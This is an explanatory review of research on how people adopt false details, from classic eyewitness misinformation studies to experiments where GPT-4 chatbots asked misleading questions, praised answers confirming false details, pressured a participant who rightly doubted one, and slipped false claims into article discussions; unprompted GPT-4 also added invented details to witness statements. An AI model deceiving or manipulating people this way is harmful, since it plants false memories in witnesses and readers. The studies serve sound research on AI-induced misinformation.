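# How people come to believe and remember false statements from AI-written text and chatbots

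## How false statements enter memory and how researchers measure it

People who read a false statement sometimes later report it as true, or even as part of something they saw. Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory*, showed students a series of photographs in which a man puts a blue candy box into a woman's bag. Three hours later, the students read an account of the same scene that described the box as red. The researchers told them that another eyewitness had written it. The next day, the researchers asked the students what colour the box was in the photographs. Many answers to questions of this kind matched the account instead of the photographs.

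Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce accounts with errors in them, and psychologists have begun to study whether people pick up those errors in the same way. In one of the earlier experiments, in 2024, a chatbot asked witnesses misleading questions. The methods come from about fifty years of research on eyewitnesses and on readers of ordinary human prose, which also provides the baseline for judging whether AI text has unusual effects. All these experiments count what can be called adoption: a person encounters a false statement in a text or conversation and later reports it as true, or as part of what they saw or read.

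### The three-stage experiment

The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus set the pattern for this research in the 1970s. Participants witness an event, usually a film or a set of slides showing a crime. After a delay, they receive an account of it that contains some wrong details, and then they take a memory test about the event. The wrong details can come from a news report, another witness's statement, leading questions or conversation. *Misinformation effects in an online sample* (Sievwright, Philipp and colleagues, 2021) mentions a typical result, in which people who watched a thief use a screwdriver report a hammer. Psychologists use the term "misinformation effect" for this tendency to report details encountered after an event as if they had been part of it. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, write that the effect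 has been replicated hundreds and possibly thousands of times.

Researchers agree less about what happens to the original memory. Perhaps the blue box never left a usable trace, and the word "red" fills a gap. Perhaps the trace existed and the new word overwrote it. Or perhaps both survive, and the person picks the wrong one at the test. Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene (2024), in *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, point out that people adopt false details more often when something strains their attention during the event, as one would expect if those details fill gaps in memory.

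Shao and colleagues looked for the traces directly by repeating their experiment with 57 people in a brain scanner and comparing patterns of activity in the hippocampus, a structure central to memory, across the three stages. While people read the false sentence about the box, the pattern was more like the one from when they viewed the matching photograph than like those for the other 49 photographs of that event. The original memory was therefore still available when the false detail arrived, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the detail simply filled a gap. Later, when people gave the false answer in the test, the pattern carried traces of both the photograph and the sentence, which does not fit well with the idea that the false detail overwrote the original. *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding* (2024) also cites behavioural experiments, with tests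 designed for the purpose, in which the original detail and its source remained accessible after misinformation. The evidence for coexisting memories is good, but one result in the scanner study complicates it. When people answered correctly, the hippocampus showed no detectable trace of the photograph at the test, and the better evidence of it came from the parietal cortex.

If both memories survive, the usual explanation for the wrong choice is a failure of source monitoring, the process of working out where a remembered detail came from. On this view, people infer a detail's source when they remember it, using cues such as how vivid it seems and how clearly they can place it in a scene. They store no reliable record of the source, so they can mistake a detail they read for one they saw in a photograph.

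To test a consequence of this idea, Smołka and Rubínová showed 309 adults four videos of surveillance missions that followed the same general story but differed in their details. The participants then watched someone else recount the first mission and get parts of it wrong. Some of the wrong details were new, while others came from a different mission. People found the new ones easier to resist. This fits source monitoring, since people who had seen a detail in another mission had to remember which video it came from. But details people have seen are also more familiar, and familiarity alone would predict the same result.

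### Errors that contradict what readers know

A witnessed event happens only once, so a person who forgets a detail, such as the colour of a box, has little to check an account against. But most adults already know a general fact like who is credited with inventing the light bulb, so one would expect them to notice a text that gets it wrong.

Elizabeth Marsh, Lisa Fazio and their co-workers have studied how false statements enter memory by using short fictional stories that mention facts about the real world. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, found that readers draw on such stories when they later answer general-knowledge questions. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, tested whether prior knowledge protects people from errors in the stories. Participants answered general-knowledge questions and, two weeks later, read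 stories containing errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On another knowledge test, they repeated errors from the stories on questions they had earlier answered correctly, even ones they had answered with the highest level of confidence. The effect was just as large for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't.

This is called knowledge neglect, the failure to use what one knows to reject a false statement while reading it. The readers had known the right answer two weeks earlier but did not use it while reading the short story, and nothing suggests that the story erased it from memory.

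It is also hard to stop readers from picking up errors from stories. In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) warned students that the stories might contain errors, but the warning did not reduce how much the students relied on them. They then gave warned readers easier stories, written for sixth-graders, because they thought simpler prose would leave more attention for checking, but this did not help either. Readers picked up fewer errors only when they had to mark errors as they read, and even then they still picked up some.

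### Repetition and the feeling of ease

Fluency, the ease with which people read and understand a text, may be part of the explanation. Ease is often a fair sign of truth, because people have usually seen true statements before. But a statement can also feel easy for reasons unrelated to its truth, and readers do not always notice the difference. The best-documented case is the illusory truth effect, in which people judge statements they have seen before to be truer than new ones. In the standard experiment, participants first see a set of statements, often while doing an unrelated task such as rating how interesting they are. They then judge the truth of a longer list of old and new statements.

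Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results that seemed to be missing from the literature, they estimated the effect of repetition on belief at 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. This modest effect varied considerably between studies. It depended on what people did when they first encountered a statement and on whether there were explicit signals that the statement was true or false. Repetition has not reliably raised belief in extremely implausible statements.

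*Illusory implications* (2025) contrasts the fluency explanation with an older proposal by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, that people at first believe any idea they entertain and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards. Ye and colleagues also discuss a theory that repetition strengthens the links between related concepts in memory, making the statement seem more coherent.

The dispute that matters most for knowledge neglect is about order: do people consult their knowledge first, or the feeling of ease? A team led by Fazio reported in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition raised belief even in statements that participants knew to be false, and argued that ease can come first. The argument rests on a simple model with three probabilities. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that the statement feels easy enough to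 pass as true, and G the chance of guessing "true" when neither helps. For a false statement, the two orders give different chances of answering "true":

- ease first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G
- knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G]

Suppose, for illustration, that K is 0.9, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. If ease comes first, the chance of accepting the falsehood rises from about 15% to about 34%. If knowledge comes first, it rises only from 5.5% to 6.5%. The two possibilities are therefore easiest to tell apart by testing well-known facts.

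*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) used a revised version of the knowledge-first model, and with it the existing data no longer clearly favoured either order. In a new experiment with 198 people, the knowledge-first model fitted the answers much better. Repetition still had an effect on wildly implausible falsehoods, but a smaller one than on plausible falsehoods. In a second experiment, hints that brought the relevant knowledge to mind made people more accurate but didn't shrink the effect of repetition. So knowledge probably protects people more than the 2015 title suggests, provided that they retrieve it.

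### Details, facts and opinions

Researchers need separate evidence for three effects that reports on AI and false memory are likely to treat as degrees of the same thing. The first is adopting a false detail of a witnessed event, such as saying the candy box was red. The second is adopting a false general fact, such as saying Franklin invented the light bulb. The third is changing an opinion, such as becoming more sympathetic to a policy or a defendant after a conversation, which can happen without acquiring any false beliefs.

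Good source monitoring protects people from the false detail much better than from the false fact. A witness who remembers that "red" came from the written account has a good reason to discard it, since the question was about the photograph. But a reader may remember that "Franklin" came from a story and still believe it, because people learn most of what they know about the world from texts and other people.

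Warnings that reduce one kind of error do not reliably reduce another either. Smołka and Rubínová review research in which warnings repeatedly reduced the misinformation effect for witnessed events, but the warnings that Marsh and Fazio gave to readers of fiction had no effect. Brassil and colleagues note very weak correlations between three kinds of false memory: adopting a suggested detail, "remembering" a word that was missing from a list, and recalling an entire event that never took place. A person prone to one of these errors is therefore not much more likely to make the others. All three are errors of memory rather than beliefs about general facts or opinions, but if they are so weakly related to each other, there is little reason to expect them to be closely related to changes of opinion.

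Opinions raise a further difficulty because they usually have no correct answer to check against. A researcher can measure how far someone's rating has moved, but the movement may come from true arguments, false ones, or the way someone presented them. A false memory also doesn't have to change an opinion. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* (2026) raises the case of a juror who misremembers or misattributes a detail of the trial but doesn't use it in the beliefs that decide the verdict. Researchers therefore can't work out how many verdicts would have changed by counting false details, or what a juror remembers from a changed verdict alone.

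### Counting adoption

To measure whether people have adopted a false detail, researchers ask about the detail they altered. They may let people describe the event freely, ask for one particular detail, or offer a choice of answers. A choice of answers is the easiest to score, but it shows the false detail to people who might never have produced it themselves.

Whatever the format, some people will give the false answer without ever having met it. They guess, or they misremember on their own, or the false answer happens to be the more plausible one. How often this happens is the control rate, and researchers need it before they can blame a text for anything. What exposure can explain is only the excess over control:

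excess over control = endorsement rate among misled people − control rate

If 50% of misled people say the box was red, and 30% of people who read nothing false also say so, the false account can explain only 20 of the 50 percentage points. Brassil and colleagues considered this comparison essential, so they excluded from their review any study without a valid control for the misleading items.

An experiment by Sievwright and colleagues shows how much error there can be without any misinformation. Ninety-nine people watched a ten-minute film of a fictional school shooting. Five to ten days later, 53 of them read an eyewitness narrative containing eight false details, and the other 46 did a word puzzle. Everyone then rated how certain they were that various statements about the film were true or false. On a measure of telling true statements from false ones, where 50% is chance and 100% is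 perfect, the misled group scored 70% and the control group scored only 77%. The two groups accepted true statements about equally often, but the misled group accepted false ones more often, which explains the gap. The word puzzle was not an ideal control, because the groups also differed in whether they had read any account at all.

Shao and colleagues made a closer comparison. Students saw eight events in photographs, with twelve critical details in each. One detail was a blue candy box. Some students then read that the box was red, some read only that there was "a candy box", and some read, correctly, that it was blue. The test offered three answers: the colour in the photograph, the colour in the false account, and a colour that had appeared in neither. The 40 students who had read false accounts chose the suggested detail 41% of the time and the third option 9% of the time. In the scanner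 version, with new participants, the figures were 42% and 14%.

These figures are a useful benchmark for ordinary written misinformation, with no AI involved. They are average shares of answers, so 41% does not mean that 41% of people formed a false memory. The 9% is how often the same misled students, answering the same questions, chose a wrong answer that nobody had suggested to them, so it is not a control rate. A student who has forgotten the colour and would otherwise have guessed white may pick red because the account mentioned red, which raises the 41% and lowers the 9%. The 32-point gap between the two figures can therefore overstate the increase over a control group. For example, if students who had read only of "a candy box" remembered the right colour 60% of the time and split their errors evenly between red and white, they would choose red 20% of the time, and the increase over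 control would be 21 points.

The misled students chose the suggested details far more often than students who read the neutral account, by about 2.4 standard deviations, so the false accounts clearly had an effect. The neutral group is the proper comparison because reading the correct colour refreshed students' memory, and those students chose the false colour less often than students who had read no colour. Comparing the misled group with them would exaggerate the false account's effect.

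### A changed memory or a trusted source

Even if people choose a false detail clearly more often after reading it than in the control condition, this does not show that anyone's memory has changed. A student may remember the box only dimly, recall that another eyewitness called it red, and decide that the eyewitness is probably right. Another may remember the blue box quite well but still defer to the account. Both will choose red, though neither remembers seeing a red box. Shao and colleagues told participants to answer from the photographs but did not warn them that the accounts might be wrong, so relying on the accounts was reasonable.

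Sievwright and colleagues thought this objection was unlikely to apply to their results. They had told people to answer from the film, and they argued that people who were simply repeating the narrative would have accepted many more of its false details. This argument rules out wholesale copying, but people could still have relied on their own memory where it was clear and on the narrative where it was not, which would produce the moderate effect that the researchers found.

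Researchers can warn people immediately before the test, after they have seen the event and read the later account. If the warning reduces adoption of false details, some of the false answers given without a warning must have reflected how people approached the task and not the loss of a memory. Smołka and Rubínová told some participants that other people's reports could conflict with the event and that they should rely on their own memory. The warning reduced adoption when participants chose among printed answers, but not when they had to recall the details themselves. Trust in the later account therefore seems to explain part of the effect, and perhaps more of it in the multiple-choice format that many questionnaires use. However, earlier experiments that Smołka and Rubínová cite found that warned people also began to reject true details because the suspect account had mentioned them.

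Researchers can also ask people whether they remember a detail from the event, the later account, or both. The misinformation effect is usually smaller when they ask this. A participant who answers "red" and says the colour was in the photograph gives much better evidence of a false memory than one who only ticks "red".

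## A chatbot that questions witnesses with misleading questions

A question can introduce a false detail, just as a written account can. Asking a witness whether there was a camera where the robbers left their car implies that the robbers had a car, even if they had none. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would adopt false details from a chatbot that asked them misleading questions about a crime. Loftus, who had long studied how the wording of questions affects witnesses, worked on the study with a group at the MIT Media Lab.

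### The robbery and the interview

The researchers recruited 200 adults online and showed them two and a half minutes of real, silent CCTV footage of an armed robbery in a supermarket. Participants could not pause the footage. After they played a short game of Pac-Man, the researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 50.

The control group had no interview and went on to the memory test. The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions about the robbery, five of them misleading. The scripted-chatbot group answered the same questions in a chat window, where the chatbot asked them one at a time and made no comment on the answers. The generative-chatbot group also answered them in a chat window, but GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, gave feedback on the answers. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

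Each misleading question included a false detail as if it were true, while asking about something else. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The others mentioned a knife, a backpack for the cash, a brown hoodie and a tattoo. People could answer "no" to the camera question without disputing that there was a car.

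A few minutes after the interview, everyone took a memory test of 25 questions. Five asked directly about the false details, for example "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" People answered on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), and the researchers counted any answer above 4 as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants took the same test again.

### The instructions to GPT-4

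The researchers wrote the misleading questions, and GPT-4 wrote only the feedback, in at most 60 words at a time. When an answer matched the facts or the false detail in one of the five misleading questions, GPT-4 had to use phrases such as "in line with the evidence". When an answer contradicted the facts or one of these false details, it had to reply that the answer did not fit the evidence or did not fit what most people said. To keep the replies from all sounding alike, the researchers' program added further instructions at random, such as to stress how important a detail was, or to confirm the event at length and add further observations.

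Chan and colleagues print an exchange in which a participant answered "yes" to the question about the camera. GPT-4 replied that this was correct and that there had been a camera where the robbers dropped off the car. It added that the camera had probably filmed the car and perhaps the robbers' faces, and it praised the participant's attention to detail. By then the participant had read about the nonexistent car three times, once in the question and twice in the reply. GPT-4 had also told them that the evidence supported their answer and given them a reason to imagine the car on film in front of the store. In the scripted condition, someone who gave the same answer would have just received the next question.

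In another exchange, the question mentioned "the robber with the tattoo", although none of the robbers had one. The participant was not sure that any of them did. GPT-4 replied that this answer did not match the records, that a tattoo might have been hard to notice, and that only a small percentage of people had observed it. In the memory test, the participant reported seeing a tattoo.

In the second exchange, GPT-4 contradicted a person who correctly doubted the tattoo, because its instructions required it to defend the false detail. A sycophantic chatbot, which tends to agree with users regardless of the truth, would have agreed with the person. The exchange therefore fits badly with one of Chan and colleagues' explanations, that sycophancy is a critical factor. The experiment measures what happens when a chatbot backs false details, but it does not show how often chatbots would do this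 without such instructions.

### What the percentages count

The table gives the share of false details that people endorsed in each test, and the excess over control in percentage points.

| Condition | First test | Excess | One week later | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | – | 20.4% | – |
| Survey | 21.6% | 10.8 | 29.2% | 8.8 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 16.0 | 28.4% | 8.0 |
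| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 25.6 | 36.8% | 16.4 |

These percentages are shares of answers. Fifty people answering five questions give 250 answers, and 91 of those in the generative group were false memories, compared with 27 in the control group. The abstract describes 36.4% as a share of users' responses, but the results section describes it as a share of users. The 91 false memories could have come from as few as 19 people, if most of them accepted all five details, or from all 50, if the errors were spread more evenly.

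In the first test, all three interviews produced more false memories than no interview, and the generative chatbot produced more than either the survey or the scripted chatbot. The evidence for its difference from the control group is strong. It exceeded the scripted chatbot by 9.6 points, with a 95% interval of about zero to 19 points, calculated from the published standard errors. Chan and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but it would not be significant under the stricter correction named in their methods section.

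The control group is also not ideal for measuring the effect of the false details alone, because it had answered no questions about the robbery, while the other three groups had just answered 25. A group that answered the 20 neutral questions, and versions of the other five without the false details, would have been a closer comparison.

An MIT Media Lab summary of the research describes AI systems as having "an unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory", but the figures do not support "unprecedented". Ordinary text can mislead people at a rate as high as the chatbot's 36.4%. Students in Shao and colleagues' study chose the suggested detail 41% of the time without any AI. The two studies used different tests, so these figures cannot show which method misleads people more.

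### Did the false memories last?

Chan and colleagues write that the number of false memories in the generative chatbot group remained constant after a week, and the rate barely changed, from 36.4% to 36.8%. But over the same week, the rate in the control group, which nobody had interviewed, almost doubled from 10.8% to 20.4%. The gap between the two groups therefore fell by more than a third, from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4.

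One could object that subtraction is too crude. A person who already believes in the car because of the chatbot cannot acquire the same false memory a second time by forgetting the video, so the errors that come with forgetting have less room to show up in the generative group. A simple model allows for this. Let c be the chance that a person endorses a false detail without any interview, and e the chance that the interview leads them to endorse it, and suppose that the two are independent. Then:

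endorsement rate = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − e)

The figures from the first test give an e of about 29%, and those from the second give about 21%. The fall is proportionally smaller but still present.

The sample is too small to measure this decline precisely. The 95% interval for the excess runs from about 17 to 34 points in the first test and from about 7 to 26 in the second. Much of the decline could be due to chance, but the constant total isn't evidence that the interview's effect was also constant.

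The first memory test asked everyone whether they had seen the car, the tattoo and the other false details, so the control group had also read about them by the second test. Some of that group's new errors may come from those questions rather than from ordinary forgetting. If so, the 20.4% baseline is too high, and 16.4 points understates how much of the interview's effect remained.

After a week, the generative group still had reliably more false memories than the control group, but no longer reliably more than the survey or scripted groups. The gap with the survey group had roughly halved, from 14.8 points to 7.6. The gap with the scripted group had hardly changed, at 8.4 points, and may well have been real, but groups of about 50 people were too small to establish it.

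Chan and colleagues also suggest that false memories from chatbots are more stable than others, because the number of false memories rose significantly in the control and survey groups but not in the two chatbot groups. This conclusion needs a direct test of whether the changes differed between groups, and they report none. The scripted chatbot group also began above the survey group and ended slightly below it, so people who had talked to a chatbot did not generally have more false memories after a week.

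### Confidence in the false memories

According to Chan and colleagues, people in the generative group were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people in the control group. The researchers scored confidence by subtracting 4 from the answer on the seven-point scale, so each false memory scored 1, 2 or 3. The average was 1.02 in the generative group and 0.475 in the control group. The control group's average is below 1, the lowest score a false memory could get, so the calculation must have included zeros.

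The published statistics indicate roughly how many people without false memories were included in the control group's average confidence score. Dividing the standard deviation by the standard error and squaring the result gives the number of values in the average, which for the control group is (0.738 / 0.111)², or about 44. The control group had only 27 false memories in all, so at most 27 people had one. At least 17 of the 44 values must therefore come from people who had no false memory to be confident about and scored zero.

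Including people with no false memories, who count as 0, mixes up how common false memories were with how confident people were in them. Suppose everyone with a false memory has a confidence of 2. If a quarter of one group and half of another have a false memory, the average confidence will be 0.5 in the first group and 1.0 in the second. The second group will seem twice as confident, even though people with false memories are equally confident in both groups. The reported difference is almost exactly this size, so it may only reflect that false memories were more common in the generative group.

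The same problem affects the scores a week later, which were 1.12 in the generative group and 0.68 in the control group. It may also explain why the interviews seemed to raise confidence in false memories but not in true ones, for which every group averaged between 2.0 and 2.3. Nearly everyone remembers something true about a robbery they have just watched, so those averages would include few zeros. Testing whether the chatbot made people surer of their errors would require comparing confidence only among people who made errors.

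### Telling witnesses that they are right

The experiment cannot show whether the difference between the two chatbots came from the language model or from the feedback, because only the GPT-4 chatbot gave feedback. Its replies told people whether they were right, repeated and embellished the false details, praised people who accepted them and pressured those who did not. A programmer could have written most of these replies in advance, because the questions were fixed and called for a yes or a no. Separating the two effects would require a scripted chatbot that gave feedback or a generative one that gave none.

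Human interviewers can increase false memories by giving feedback too. The psychologist Maria Zaragoza and her colleagues showed this in *Interviewing Witnesses* (2001), using a method called forced confabulation. People watch a video, and an interviewer then asks them about things that never happened in it and insists on an answer, so they have to make one up. The interviewer either told people that their invented answer was correct or gave a neutral "O.K." A week later, according to *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023), people who had been told they were correct had more false memories of their inventions, were more confident in them, and were more likely to give the same invented answer again.

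The feedback in that study closely resembles GPT-4's "Your answer is correct", but Zaragoza's witnesses had to invent the false details, while Chan's were given them in the questions. This difference may be smaller than it seems, because asking about something that never happened also suggests that it did. Riesthuis and colleagues warn that the forced confabulation effect might come partly from such questions, not only from inventing an answer.

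It is uncertain how much confirmatory feedback increases false memories. Riesthuis and colleagues found four studies of it but could calculate an effect size from only one, so they described the results in words. The studies pointed to more false memories after confirmatory feedback than after neutral feedback. In one, Hanba and Zaragoza (2007) found that people who had received confirmatory feedback later repeated their made-up answers more often, faster and with less doubt. This could make it harder for people to notice their own errors, since an answer that comes quickly can feel like a memory.

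Feedback could therefore explain the whole gap between the two chatbots. But GPT-4 may also have contributed in other ways, for instance by tailoring its replies to what people wrote, as it did with the participant who doubted the tattoo. To find out, researchers would need to compare scripted and generative chatbots that give the same verdicts on the same answers.

The survey and the scripted chatbot allow a cleaner comparison, because both asked the same questions and neither gave feedback. They differed in format (a form or a chat) and in whether people thought an AI police chatbot was questioning them. In the first test, the scripted chatbot produced 5.2 points more false memories than the survey (95% interval about −3 to 14). This is not good evidence that a conversation without feedback misleads people more than a form does, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

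### A human interviewer for comparison

Chan and colleagues had no human interviewer, so their results cannot show whether a chatbot misleads witnesses more than a police officer who asks the same questions and gives the same feedback. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial comparison, with interviewers who were not trying to mislead. In that study, 78 children aged six to eight watched short videos of an adult and a child playing a game. University students then interviewed 38 of the children, and ChatGPT supplied the questions for the other 40. The students and ChatGPT received almost identical guidelines, which warned against leading questions.

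Children gave about two false details per interview when ChatGPT wrote the questions, and about three and a half when the students did. ChatGPT asked about 11 questions per interview and the students about 23, which probably explains the difference, since the number of false details per question did not differ detectably. The children reported about the same number of distinct correct details in both conditions. Closed questions of the kind the guidelines discouraged made up 63% of ChatGPT's questions and 58% of the students'.

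A researcher read ChatGPT's questions aloud, and nobody told the children who had written them, so the comparison doesn't measure any effect of believing that one is talking to a machine. It gave no sign that ChatGPT's questions were more misleading than those of untrained students. Trained interviewers might have done better than both.

An interview by a chatbot can also help witnesses remember. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, developed a chatbot that asks people brief questions soon after an event. Answering them improved people's memory in a detailed interview with a human a week later, probably because they had practiced recalling what they saw. Chan's interviews gave people similar practice, but with questions that contained errors.

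### Memory, deference and replication

Like readers who trust a written account, some of Chan's participants may have accepted the chatbot's suggestion that there was a car without remembering one. The chatbot presented itself as part of a police investigation and referred to records that participants could not see. The test asked what people had seen, but the researchers did not warn them beforehand that the interview might have contained errors. The right answer to all five questions was "no", so anything that made people more likely to say "yes" would have raised the count of false memories.

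Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, investigated how much of the classic effect comes from deference of this kind. The study, which Loftus also co-authored, repeated one of her 1978 experiments online. People watched a car accident made with a video game and later read statements from supposed fellow witnesses, some of which described the wrong traffic sign. Misled people chose the correct sign less often than a control group. In a second experiment, the researchers offered four answers instead of two and had people bet points on their choice, which gave them a reason to answer from their own memory. The effect was smaller but did not disappear. The researchers concluded that people's ideas about which answer the experimenter expects explain only part of the misinformation effect.

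No comparable test has shown how much of the effect in the chatbot experiment came from changed memories and how much from deference. Deference may well account for more of the effect there than in Wiechert's study, because the chatbot claimed to be comparing people's answers with evidence, while Wiechert's fellow witnesses offered only their own accounts.

No one seems to have published a direct replication of Chan and colleagues' experiment. The same MIT group has published two follow-up studies, which both found that AI material can mislead people, but neither repeated the witness interview. In one, 200 people saw photographs and then AI-altered versions of them, and videos made from the altered photographs roughly doubled false recollections compared with seeing the originals again. In the other, a chatbot slipped false details into a discussion of an article. Wiechert and colleagues'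 replication supports only the older finding behind the survey condition, so the evidence for the generative chatbot's additional effect still comes from 50 people.

### Who was most susceptible

Before collecting data, Chan and colleagues publicly registered the prediction that age, gender and education would influence how strongly chatbots affected people. None of the three had a statistically significant effect. The researchers nevertheless counted this hypothesis as supported, because other characteristics predicted false memories. People had more false memories if they were less familiar with chatbots, more familiar with AI technology in general, or more interested in crime investigations.

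These results are exploratory. The analysis tested 17 predictors, so on average nearly one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Interest in crime is the weakest of the three findings and would not remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The two kinds of familiarity would, but they are hard to interpret because their estimated effects are opposite. Each effect is estimated while holding the other kind of familiarity constant, and people who know a lot about AI have usually used chatbots too. The result therefore depends heavily on the unusual people who are high on one and low on the other.

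The analysis also did not test whether these characteristics changed the effect of one kind of interview compared with another. People interested in crime may have been more susceptible to the chatbot, or they may have made more errors about the robbery regardless of what happened afterwards.

### Writing a witness statement with GPT-4

Outside a laboratory, few chatbots are instructed to defend a false detail. A witness is more likely to use an ordinary one, perhaps for help writing a statement. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave 28 people this task. Participants watched a confusing, silent 36-second surveillance video of a robbery, waited 15 minutes, and then wrote a witness statement with GPT-4's help. They could use GPT-4 however they liked.

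Thirteen people used GPT-4 in its default form. The other 15 used a version that the researchers had given instructions based on official guidance for interviewing eyewitnesses. If a person mentioned a vehicle, this version could ask what colour it was but not whether it was red. An hour after finishing, everyone answered 50 questions about the video with "yes", "no" or "unsure".

The two groups scored almost the same, averaging 24.23 correct answers with the default version and 24.20 with the guided one. With so few people, the 95% interval around the difference extends about 3.4 questions in either direction, so the guidance may still have made a difference. The scores also can't show whether GPT-4 helped or harmed anyone's memory, because every group used it to write their statements and nobody took a test beforehand. The researchers had tried a condition without GPT-4 in a pilot study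 but left it out of the main experiment. They skipped the earlier test because the pilot suggested that taking it could affect people's memories.

The one statistically significant difference was that people who had used the default version judged the intruder more harshly. But this was one of four scales for interpreting the robbery, and with four comparisons there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one will pass the 5% threshold by luck. The scale also measured people's opinions rather than their memories.

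The interviews and chat records are more useful, because they show what GPT-4 did without instructions to mislead. It asked one person whether an accomplice had been acting as a lookout, which introduces an accomplice much as Chan's question introduced a car. It also added details to people's statements. One participant noticed that it had described voices, though the video was silent, and got it to correct the text. The same person was unsure whether it had added some other details, and left them in because they didn't know how to correct them.

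Some people also treated the absence of an objection as confirmation. One participant who used the guided version assumed for the moment that the account was right because "it didn't say I was wrong". GPT-4 had no access to the video, so it could not have checked the account. This participant took encouragement alone as the kind of confirmation that Zaragoza's interviewers had to give explicitly, by telling people that their answers were correct.

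Zhou and colleagues did not count how many invented details stayed in the statements, or check whether people later remembered them as part of the video. They did notice that people rejected additions that plainly did not fit, such as sounds or a fire. When GPT-4 got the number of people or the colour of their clothes wrong, participants were less certain and usually blamed their own poor memory.

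## A chatbot that slips false details into a discussion of an article

A chatbot can also mislead people about something they have just read. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave people an article, then either a summary of it or a discussion of it with a chatbot. They then tested whether people remembered false details from the summary or discussion as part of the article. The study came from the group that ran the robbery experiment, again with Loftus. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than the one that questioned the witnesses, wrote both the summaries and the chatbot's replies, so the experiment compares the two formats without comparing either to human-written text.

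### The articles and the test

*Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with 180 people recruited online, half women and half men, with an average age of 35. Each person read one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development, or shoplifting in the UK. After the participants did a short unrelated task, the researchers randomly assigned them to five groups of 36, with 12 readers of each article in every group.

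One group did nothing further before the test. A second group read an honest summary of their article, and a third read a misleading one. The last two groups discussed the article with a chatbot, which was honest for one group and misleading for the other. The misleading summaries and chatbots mixed false details with correct points from the article.

Everyone then answered 15 questions, each about whether a different point had appeared in the original article. Ten of the points had appeared in it, and five were false details. People answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" and rated their confidence in each answer.

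Three features of this test make its results easier to interpret. People could say they did not know, which should reduce guessing. The questions covered both true and false points, so someone who tended to say "yes" would get the true points right and the false ones wrong. Because the questions were about the article, people could believe a false detail and still answer correctly that they had not read it there.

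### How the chatbot introduced false details

An anonymous blog post about the study, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, gives an example from the shoplifting discussions. The article described security measures in British shops. The chatbot responded to a participant's mention of regulation by bringing up rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for funding surveillance. It then asked what the participant thought about the balance between security and privacy.

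As in the camera question from the robbery experiment, the false detail in this reply is incidental, and the question is about something else. A participant could answer the privacy question thoughtfully without considering whether the grants were a pretext, and might even assume in the answer that they were.

But the chatbot called the claim a rumour and did not attribute it to the article. Someone who trusted the chatbot completely would have believed that there were such rumours, but that belief would not have been a reason to think the article mentioned them. If that person later reported reading about the pretext in the article, that would be good evidence of a source-monitoring error. The evidence would be weaker for a false detail that the chatbot presented as a point from the article, because people might assume that it remembered the article better than they did.

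### What people remembered

According to Hedrih, the people who talked with the misleading chatbot reported the most false details and recognised the fewest true ones of the five groups. The blog post gives their rate of false memories as 2.92 times that of the control group, which only read the article. The ratio in the robbery experiment was similar, at about 3.4. The difference in percentage points depends on the control group's rate, so the ratio alone is not enough to calculate it. With a ratio of 2.92, the difference would be 19 points if the control rate was 10%, and 48 points if it was 25%.

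Accounts of the misleading summary's effect differ. The abstract states that the summary increased false memories. Flam, in *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, a newspaper column that quotes Pataranutaporn, says that misleading summaries and chatbots can both easily insert false memories. But Hedrih reports that the summary group had only slightly more false memories than the control and honest groups, and that the difference could have been due to chance. These accounts are compatible if the average rose but the increase was not statistically significant.

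With 36 people in each group, even a difference of half a standard deviation would reach statistical significance only a little more than half the time, so the result is weak evidence that misleading summaries are harmless. The older research gives strong reasons to think they are harmful. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, written accounts with false details had an effect of about 2.4 standard deviations.

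The summaries may have had so little effect by comparison partly because of timing. Shao's students waited three hours before reading the false account and took the test a day later, while Pataranutaporn's participants did everything in one session, with the article still fresh in their minds. The option to answer "unsure" and the questions about where a detail came from probably reduced the effect too. The conversation therefore had a larger effect than an unusually weak case of written misinformation. The MIT Media Lab summary compares the chatbot with "traditional text-based misinformation delivery methods", but the experiment tested only one, a summary that people read soon after the article.

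The results for true details help to rule out the possibility that the misleading chatbot merely made people more inclined to answer "yes". That would have led them to recognise more of the true points as well, but they recognised fewer. They were also less confident in their memories of true points than people in the honest groups. According to Flam, Pataranutaporn said that misleading summaries had similar harmful effects, although Hedrih reports that the summary group's loss of true details was also within the range of chance.

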